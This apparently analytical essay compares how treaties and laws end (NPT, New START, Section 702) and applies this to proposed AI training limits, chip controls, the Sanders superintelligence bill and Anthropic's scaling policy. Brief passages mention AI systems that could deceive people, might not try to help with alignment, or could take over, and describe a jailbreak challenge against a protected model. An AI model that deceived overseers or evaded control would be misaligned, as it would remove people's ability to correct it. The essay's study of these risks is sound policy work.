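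*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over a proposed meeting on the Middle East zone that the 1995 conference had endorsed to get the treaty extended. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its army was occupying. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept, and the president of the conference decided not to put the final draft forward.

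That draft had already shrunk from 13 pages to eight, and the five nuclear powers, who disagreed about much else, had worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that one of the deleted principles was that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Malaysia had warned in 1995 that people might read the extension as legalising the five arsenals "for eternity".

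The treaty's members adopt review documents by consensus, so a government whose conduct is under review can block the findings. After the 2026 review conference failed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that every legal obligation under the treaty remained in force. This helps limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because states that promised not to build them are still bound by that promise. But it also means that any government, including a nuclear power, can block a review and lose only some goodwill. The next review conference is in 2031.

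The nuclear powers therefore benefited from making the treaty permanent. It is less clear that the other states would have done better by keeping the end date. In 1995 Malaysia argued for keeping it on the grounds that the two largest arsenals had grown from 38,700 warheads to 40,000 since 1970. But the treaty had an end date throughout those 25 years, so a distant deadline had evidently not produced much disarmament. The limited pressure there was came shortly before the conference, when the United States gave the test ban strong and consistent support.

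The non-nuclear countries' threat to let the treaty expire was also weak. The treaty stops their neighbours from building bombs, so its expiry would have hurt many of them more than it hurt the United States or Russia. Under Indonesia's plan, the next decision would have come in 2020, and a country that doubted the treaty would survive that decision might have started preparing to build a bomb long before then. I don't think anyone can say with much confidence how these effects would have balanced.

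### New START runs out

New START was much shorter-lived than the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a firmer end date. The United States and Russia signed it in April 2010, and it came into force on 5 February 2011. Each country could deploy at most 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 long-range missiles and bombers, and could have at most 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Both countries met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

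Under Article XIV, New START would expire after ten years unless the United States and Russia extended it, and a new agreement could replace it sooner. If either country raised the question of an extension, they would consider it jointly, and they could extend the treaty "for a period of no more than five years", according to NTI's copy of the text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The Russian state news agency TASS describes this as a single extension.

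The United States and Russia had earlier let New START's predecessor, START I, expire on 5 December 2009, fourteen months before New START took effect. But negotiations on the replacement were well advanced when START I expired, and a looser treaty from 2002 still limited deployed warheads. The gap may have made expiry look less dangerous than it was.

New START's first deadline came in February 2021. The Trump administration had tried to use it to get stricter verification and some limits on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down. The Biden administration then agreed to the full five-year extension on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have ended. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that Antony Blinken, the new secretary of state, would use the time to pursue diplomacy on all of Russia's nuclear weapons and on the dangers from China's growing arsenal.

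The two governments did not use the five years. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending New START. The treaty allows a country to withdraw on three months' notice but has no provision for suspending it.

By 2026 New START could not be extended again. The two governments could have amended the treaty or written a new one, but either would have needed ratification. In the United States that takes two-thirds of the senators voting, and New START had passed by 71 votes to 26, only six more than it needed. The governments could also have agreed informally to keep to the limits. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that President Putin offered to do this for a year while they worked on a successor, and that President Trump turned him down. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

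The treaty's expiry by default probably mattered more than the rule that allowed only one extension. A second extension would still have needed both governments to agree, and Trump had refused something much less demanding. To end the treaty, the United States only had to let the date pass. Had the treaty continued until one side withdrew, the United States would have had to give notice and explain which "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, though it might well have done so.

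### What ended with New START, and what replaced it

New START's limits on warheads, missiles and bombers ended in February 2026, but much of the verification had stopped long before. Each country could conduct up to 18 inspections a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) explains that the pandemic halted them in 2020 and that the war in Ukraine then got in the way of resuming them. For most of the treaty's five-year extension, each government relied largely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying, which shows that oversight can lapse well before a treaty expires.

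Expiry also ended the two countries' lesser-known obligations to exchange data about their weapons and notify each other of changes. It also ended their promises not to interfere with the satellites and other national means that each used to watch the other, and not to hide weapons from them. These obligations had made it easier to check compliance with the limits from a distance.

Nothing binding has replaced the treaty. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks*. Their declaration set no limits and, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*, no timetable. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament and harshly criticises the meeting, points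 out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

The deadline gave an advantage to whichever government minded expiry less. In 2020 the Trump administration was prepared to let New START expire and hoped this would win concessions from Russia, but it lost the election before it could see whether that would work. In 2026 Russia wanted more time and had no way to get it. Expiry left the United States free to build up its arsenal against Russia and China together, though Russia became free to expand its own. The treaty had never covered China, so China gave up nothing. The American government wants China included in any new agreement, but China considers its arsenal far too small for that. Russia and the United States still hold about 86% of the world's warheads.

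New START is an awkward precedent for a treaty between the leading AI powers. Its parties had long experience of arms control, met their limits on time, and had fifteen years' notice of the final date. Even so, a third country's rise made one of them doubt that a two-party treaty was worth having. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined New START and other treaties as models for AI agreements and found none that specified the conditions under which its work would be finished.

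### Section 702 and the habit of renewal

Section 702 is a law rather than a treaty, so one legislature can renew and change it at the same time. It lets the government collect foreigners' emails, calls and messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. A special court approves the general rules and categories of surveillance, normally once a year. When Americans communicate with a target, their messages are collected too, and the FBI can search the collection for a particular American's messages. The main dispute at recent renewals has been whether the FBI should need a warrant for these searches.

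The programme grew out of a temporary law, the Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007 to last 180 days. Congress extended it by 15 days, then let it expire in February 2008 during an argument over whether to protect telephone companies from lawsuits about earlier surveillance. Surveillance that the government had already authorised could still continue for up to a year. Congress created Section 702 that July and gave the companies their protection.

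| Law | House vote | Senate vote | Expiry date it set | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Amendments Act of 2008 | 293–129 | 69–28 | 31 December 2012 | Created Section 702 |
| Renewal of December 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | 31 December 2017 | None of substance |
| Renewal of January 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | 31 December 2023 | FBI needs a court order to read search results in some ordinary criminal cases |
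| Renewal of April 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | April 2026 | Tighter rules for FBI searches, but more companies must assist |

Congress missed two of these dates and passed short extensions, to 19 January 2018 and 19 April 2024. Opposition to renewal in the Senate has also grown, from 24% of senators voting in 2012 to 36% in 2024.

The power ends unless its supporters can pass a bill, which helps its critics, but less than it seems to. Few members of Congress want to be blamed for an attack that the programme might have prevented, so many who dislike its terms will vote to renew it rather than let it lapse. Oh's model of renewal, described earlier, would predict this. The court's approvals also make the deadline less forceful. Shortly before the 2024 expiry date, the court approved another year of surveillance, and the government could argue that this approval would remain valid even if the law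 lapsed.

Still, the critics won a shorter renewal in 2024. After a group of Republicans stopped the bill from reaching the House floor, the leadership won some of them back by cutting the renewal from five years to two. An amendment to require warrants for searches about Americans then failed on a tie, 212–212. The leadership would probably not have allowed that vote if the law had no expiry date.

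The deadline also helped the government. The 2024 law widened the definition of companies that must assist with surveillance, and critics could not easily block that change without blocking the whole renewal. Anyone who can add a clause to a bill that has to pass gains the same advantage. Each renewal of an AI law with an expiry date might likewise bring both new safeguards and new exemptions.

### How often expiry dates make a difference

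Surveillance law also includes a power that did end. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records, expired in March 2020. Majorities in both the House and Senate voted to renew it in some form, but they passed different versions and Congress never reconciled them.

In other areas, expiry has little effect. Congress authorises many federal programmes for a fixed number of years, then keeps funding them after the authorisation expires. The Congressional Budget Office put this spending at about $516 billion for 2024, including veterans' health care, whose authorisation expired in the 1990s. The expiry dates were supposed to make Congress review each programme, but because the funding continues, Congress can put off the review for decades.

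Such figures make it difficult to give a single renewal rate for temporary laws. Veterans' health care would count as not renewed, although nobody lost treatment, and Section 702 would count as renewed each time, even though its terms changed. Fagan and Bilgel's study of congressional bills does not provide a rate either, because they measured whether bills with time limits passed, not whether Congress later renewed them.

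The evidence on scrutiny has a similar weakness. Congress changed almost nothing when it renewed Section 702 in 2012, and rather more in later renewals. The law had an expiry date every time, but by the later renewals people knew more about the surveillance. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing how it worked, and later court opinions revealed that the FBI had repeatedly broken the rules for searches. The deadline gave Congress an occasion to act on this information but had not brought it to light, and in 2012 most members had renewed the law without it.

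## International limits on AI training and the conditions for lifting them

New START and Section 702 had deadlines that did not depend on whether the rules were still needed. Governments that agreed to stop developing more powerful AI could avoid this problem by making the end of the halt depend on safety. They would then have to agree on what counts as safe, who judges it, and what happens if the judges disagree.

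In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty to halt work toward superintelligence. MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and as many other countries as possible would join. The team says it has no expertise in international law and that its numbers are best guesses.

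### A halt without an end date

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no approval.

Some developers had already used more training compute than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

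Inspectors can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips and move it to a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be slow.

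Limits on computation become less effective as algorithms improve. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to look for secret projects. The team puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies at roughly 5,000, few enough to keep track of. It dislikes restricting research, but without the ban, governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were policing ordinary home computers.

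An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The head of its technical body could change the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore make an emergency tightening lapse by withholding its approval.

The agreement has no end date. The council would hold a review conference for all members every three years, though according to the commentary, AI may change too fast even for that schedule. The conference could only hold discussions, and amendments would take effect when the council agreed on them, without a vote by anyone else. Either the United States or China could keep the halt in force for everyone, and together they could lift it, even if other countries thought that lifting it might kill their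 citizens.

A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same grounds as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During those 12 months, it would have to hand over or disable its monitored chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb the facilities.

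This might work against a small country, but the United States or China seems unlikely to give up its chips because a treaty requires it, and the rest of the world could hardly force either of them. The commentary mentions stronger measures that the draft leaves out, including chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Even a superpower that withdrew from the halt would then lose its computing power unless the other countries acted to restore it.

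### What would have to change before the halt ended

MIRI's team suggests some conditions for lifting the restrictions but leaves the details open. There should be a strong field of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and it should have a years-long record of success. There should also be an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Finally, development would resume in a cautious, globally monitored project. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

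These conditions are in the paper's main text but not in the treaty's articles on duration and revision. Under those articles, the halt would end when the United States and China agreed to end it, for whatever reason. Writing the conditions into the treaty would oblige the two governments to explain why they were lifting the halt early, although it would not bind them, because they could amend the treaty.

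The team expects that meeting the conditions could take decades. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work the first time on systems strong enough to do so, because a failure at that point would be permanent. Success on the weaker systems is limited evidence that the methods will work on the stronger ones, since the weaker systems pose an easier problem.

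Others think a deadline of a few years might leave enough time if AI did most of the alignment research. MIRI accepts that this might work for a sufficiently cautious developer, but considers it an irresponsible gamble because early systems might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be trying to help. If MIRI is right, any deadline of a few years would arrive with the alignment problem unsolved.

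The paper's third appendix lays out a gradual route to the agreement, because governments are not ready to sign it now. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips. Next they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and warn each other of very large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. The world would use the fifth stage to solve alignment and the other problems, and the sixth to introduce superintelligence safely.

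None of these stages has a date or a test for moving to the next. By the team's own reasoning, this is risky because delay makes a halt harder. Chips spread to more places, and if somebody trains a dangerous model before a halt, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Two governments could spend years building confidence and then find that the limits they had been preparing no longer worked.

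### Judging a condition for relaxing the limits

Finke discusses in more detail how a limit could be lifted. He imagines an agreement to limit training computation, signed by China and the members of NATO but not by some weaker countries. The signatories cannot shut down one another's data centres, so a government that breaks the agreement mainly damages its own reputation. When a relaxation condition is met, the limit rises. Finke calls a condition that ends the agreement a termination condition.

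He judges each kind of condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy is whether the condition shows that the risks really have been dealt with. It should do so even if companies try to satisfy it on paper, or if opponents of AI try to prevent anyone from satisfying it.
- Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, using evidence that all the signatories trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty is whether a government has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
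- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He would give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The less they feared AI, the more they would care about the other three.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
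|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

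An agreement with no relaxation condition continues until every party consents to end it. If they all consent, the risk has probably fallen, but one government could refuse long after the danger has passed. (The table rates precedent for this option as medium, but Finke's text rates it as low.) An extraordinary-events clause lets each government decide when to leave. This protects sovereignty, but other governments may dispute the decision, as many still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

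Governments could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents before lifting the limits. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. This condition's high rating for verifiability seems too high because, as Finke acknowledges, it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause an incident on purpose. More fundamentally, a few years without serious incidents involving limited models would provide little evidence about the safety of unlimited ones.

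A global AI project rates highly for verifiability because everyone could see whether it existed. But creating it would mostly leave the project to decide when to continue training. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could also keep the limits in place by staying out.

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy. Preparedness covers technical safety and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. A council of experts might estimate the chance that unrestricted AI would cause human extinction over the next 25 years. But governments might weigh the dangers differently from the council, and few would let it overrule them on such an important question.

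The council could instead judge whether developers have met a narrower technical goal, such as a mathematical proof that a system's harmful outputs are very rare, a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers, or a model that withstands determined attackers. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that relied on the first test would have relaxed the limits too soon.

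The high rating for accuracy therefore applies to an ideal version of the condition, which nobody has yet written. Finke does not recommend any of these tests, and says that none would be enough alone. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, go further and argue that regulating models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. This uncertainty is a reason to stop development, but it would also make it very hard for an expert council to certify that restarting is safe.

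The last option is to agree on the limits now and write the conditions for relaxing them later. Finke takes this idea from the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed countries to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would put the binding limits first. He gives this option no rating for accuracy or verifiability because both depend on the later conditions.

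### Preparing for the day the limits expire

A fixed date for lifting the limits is easy to verify because no government has to reveal secrets or trust another country's experts. But the date is likely to be inaccurate because whoever chooses it has to guess how research will go. A date set in 2027 for 2032 stays the same whether researchers solve alignment in 2029 or have made no progress by 2031.

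Developers can make the date even less accurate by preparing for it. Finke points out that if they expect the limits to expire, they can use the remaining time to prepare for a much larger effort by stockpiling chips, building data centres, collecting training data and designing models.

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP but lets companies buy as many chips as they like for running existing models. On the day it expires, one company has the equivalent of a million H100s. If it used them all for training at 40% of their theoretical speed, it could complete a run of about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 34 times the old cap, in 100 days.

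Better algorithms would add to the jump. If efficiency had improved threefold a year for five years, each operation would do the work of 243 at the start, and the run would be equivalent to one more than 8,000 times as large as the original cap allowed. This estimate is probably too high, because researchers often need large experiments to improve their algorithms, and the cap would have ruled some of those out. But even the 34-fold jump from hardware alone would come within a few months, just when oversight had ended.

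Stockpiling could also make expiry more likely. A company that had spent billions of dollars preparing would lobby hard against an extension, and everyone who wanted to influence the decision would know when to try.

Finke accepts that governments might have to extend the limits to cover such preparations, which would make the limits harder to enforce. The MIRI draft gives some idea of how far the limits might have to extend. It would monitor almost every large cluster and ban much of the relevant research, yet it would still allow countries to own chips that could train a powerful model if the monitoring ended. Stockpiling before expiry is less of a concern under the draft only because the draft has no expiry date.

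### Five years to agree on the conditions

Finke recommends an agreement that would last five years. During that time, the members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits and, later, to decide whether those conditions had been met. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

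The members have five years to agree on the conditions, but meeting them could take much longer. Strict conditions could keep the limits in place for decades, which makes the plan closer to MIRI's than it first appears. If the members don't agree in time, only a fixed time limit remains, which Finke rates low in his table on the criterion he considers most important.

A government that wants the limits to expire can simply object to every proposed condition as too strict or too vague, then decline to extend the agreement. NATO has 32 members, so with China, 33 governments would have to agree. If each had a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.95³³, or about 18%. The real chance is probably higher, because many allies would follow the United States. But the United States or China could still end the agreement alone.

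One variation would let a chosen group of members approve the conditions. This would stop a small country from holding up everyone else, but any group that mattered would have to include the United States and China, whose companies would have the most to gain if the limits expired.

If the limits continued until the members agreed on conditions for lifting them, the advantage would instead go to governments that were behind in AI. Such a government could stop its rivals from pulling further ahead by rejecting every proposal.

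A milder default could reduce the reward for refusing. For example, the cap might triple each year until the members agreed. Governments could then neither remove the limit nor freeze it permanently by rejecting every proposal. Stockpiled chips would also be less useful, because their owners could not use them all at once. Finke already expects the cap to rise gradually as members meet the conditions, so it could also rise gradually when talks fail. However, one of those increases might permit a catastrophic model, and nobody would have to show beforehand that the increase was safe.

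The plan also does not specify whether members could extend the agreement more than once. If only one extension were allowed, they would have at most seven years to agree on the conditions, and a government that wanted the agreement to expire would only have to wait for the extension to end.

### Four months to leave

Finke bases the notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. In his scenario, a country that has not signed acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, although the shortest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre was 12 months. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to exceed the limit by the time the outsider could start training.

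A four-month notice period is short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 72% had a notice period at least that long. Four months could still be too long if the signatories were late to discover a data centre in a country outside the agreement, or if data centres could be built faster. Governments could accept a longer period if they tracked chips well enough to detect such a project early. The right length therefore depends on how well they can monitor countries that never agreed to inspections.

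The withdrawal clause also affects how far the signatories can trust one another. If the limits cover training but not construction, a member that wants to race could give notice, spend the four months building, and start a huge training run on the day it leaves. The other members would have the same four months to decide whether to follow, and most of the leading ones probably would, so the five-year promise would protect members for only four months at a time.

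Finke includes the clause because he thinks an outsider might realistically catch up. Otherwise he would leave it out, partly because he considers the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 a relative success. That treaty limited the size and guns of warships, had a minimum term of about 14 years, and required two years' notice to end it. It is still a rather discouraging model, because several parties broke it in spirit or outright, and it ended after Japan gave notice.

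### Stopping the production of training chips

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised a different kind of pause in Mint in October 2026. They belong to a group of researchers whose report concludes that governments could sustain a global pause by stopping the manufacture of chips that can train frontier models, though the professors leave policymakers to decide whether to pause. Factories would make only chips designed to run approved models. Some of these would have a model's structure and weights built into the hardware, so they could run that model but could not practically train a new one. Governments would phase out older chips as the new ones replaced them.

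Under this "hardwired pause", few suitable chips would eventually be left to stockpile. If governments ended the pause, manufacturers would have to resume making training chips before a rush to train larger models could begin. Other countries would therefore have warning of the rush, which a treaty's expiry date cannot provide.

Few companies can make advanced chips, which should make limits on AI training easier to enforce. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on the chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm. Somebody might train a small model in secret, but going well beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the developer would have to persuade inspectors throughout that the chips were doing something else.

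The professors think the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. This is an estimate of how long the controls would work, not a term that governments have agreed. It seems optimistic if past trends continue, because a threefold efficiency gain each year amounts to about 59,000-fold over ten years. A training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 1.7 × 10²¹. A single H100 running at full speed could complete that in 20 days, and controls on a few factories would not prevent it.

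Progress would probably slow once researchers lost access to large training runs, and nobody knows whether efficiency gains can continue for so long. But the hardwired pause would last a decade only if progress slowed a great deal. To slow it, the MIRI draft bans much of the research directly. The professors suggest that internationally supervised sites could still use training chips for some research, which would let science continue but might also produce efficiency gains that shorten the pause.

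They acknowledge that governments would also need a thorough count of existing chips and close monitoring of the factories, and that American and Chinese leaders might lose patience. The companies whose models were approved when the pause began could become monopolists, because nobody could train a competing frontier model. AI companies usually push for looser rules, but these would have a financial reason to push for keeping the pause after the danger had passed.

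### A permanent ban with a temporary pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in the US Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later.

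The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. The head of the department would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, companies could not train or modify such systems or deploy any that they had not already released. Afterwards, they would need federal approval for new ones. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

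The pause would end when the regulator was ready, whether or not AI had become safer. A president who opposed the pause could fill the department quickly and issue weak rules. One who supported it could leave posts empty or keep revising the rules, and Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department. A bill that requires the department to be fully staffed makes the pause easier to prolong, because a few vacancies might be enough.

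Sanders's March 2026 bill would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If Congress were too divided to pass such a law, the moratorium would continue, whereas the pause in the superintelligence bill could end without another vote in Congress.

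The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the law defines superintelligence. The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The performance test is so broad that companies and regulators could disagree about whether some existing models already meet it. The Standard describes a narrower test in the House bill, under which a system must surpass people in most fields. These differences matter more in a permanent ban because it has no scheduled review to correct a bad definition.

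Many people who want to stop superintelligence would eventually accept it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the data-centre bill, quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Finke's accuracy criterion leaves out public support, but people might reasonably refuse to live with superintelligence even if experts judged it safe.

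A permanent law is still easier to end than the MIRI treaty in one respect, because a later Congress could repeal it without China's consent. The repeal would have to pass both chambers, though, and the president could veto it.

The United States could not stop AI training in the rest of the world by itself. MIRI's team estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Creating a department, staffing it and writing its rules could easily take longer. Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would not depend on other countries joining.

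That is one reason Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian governments would build powerful AI first and thinks companies can build it safely if they slow down. According to Common Dreams, Casar replied to Amodei's legislative proposals on 30 November 2026 by calling again for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

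The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress. Its Republican majority has struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

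## Dated pauses and capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI paused their own work, which AI companies can do without a treaty or an act of Congress. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had asked for something similar in March 2023, when it published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model of the day, for at least six months. No leading company did so.

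Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, the value of a pause depends on the work people can do during it, and by 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

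### From a promise to halt to a promise to report

Six months after the letter, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Instead of a date, the policy used capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This made caution the default, since late safety work would delay the model. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and the policies have influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

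Anthropic decided for itself from the start whether its models had reached its thresholds, and the 2024 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave it more discretion. The company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because the best tests changed too often, and relaxed one of the triggers for a full assessment from three months of accumulated improvements to six. Under one edition of the policy from before 2026, if a model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

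Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends provisional commitments of this kind. He argues that rigorous methods for managing AI risk could take decades to develop, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and improve them with experience. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the open questions. Anthropic revises its framework often and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July. But a company can loosen a commitment as easily as tighten it, and is most tempted to do so when keeping the commitment starts to require sacrifices.

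Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made the largest change by dropping the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, so whether Anthropic would have kept the promise under that pressure was never tested.

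GovAI thinks that, on balance, honesty about such constraints is better than commitments companies will not follow, but it adds that the result depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. Nathan Calvin, by contrast, listed the change among reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos models and supporting export controls.

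The remaining part of Anthropic's old promise depends on its competitors. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay even if Anthropic's own model were no safer.

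Under a second commitment, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it can match them. Neither commitment's conditions seem likely to hold for long. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart, so a clear lead will be rare, and the second commitment will not apply if even one competitor is careless.

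### Dates that Anthropic sets and moves

Version 3.0 also created two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment and other safety work, many of them with target dates. A Risk Report explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify going ahead. The table compares the main provisions of version 3.0, with one later amendment.

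| Provision | Timing | Who decides | What follows a miss or a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap goals | Target dates | Anthropic | The next Risk Report must discuss it |
| Risk Reports | Every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and the trust as well | A roughly annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
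| Outside comment on a Risk Report | Anthropic asks for it within 30 days | Anthropic chooses the reviewers; since April 2026 its trust has had to approve them | No stated penalty |
| Delay while in the lead | No date | Anthropic | The delay ends if the lead does |
| The policy itself | No expiry date | The board, after consulting the trust | Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect |

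Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to protect its mission, must both approve a Risk Report when a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies already create. Version 3.2 gave the trust its say over reviewers and let it request outside reviews, according to Anthropic's revision log.

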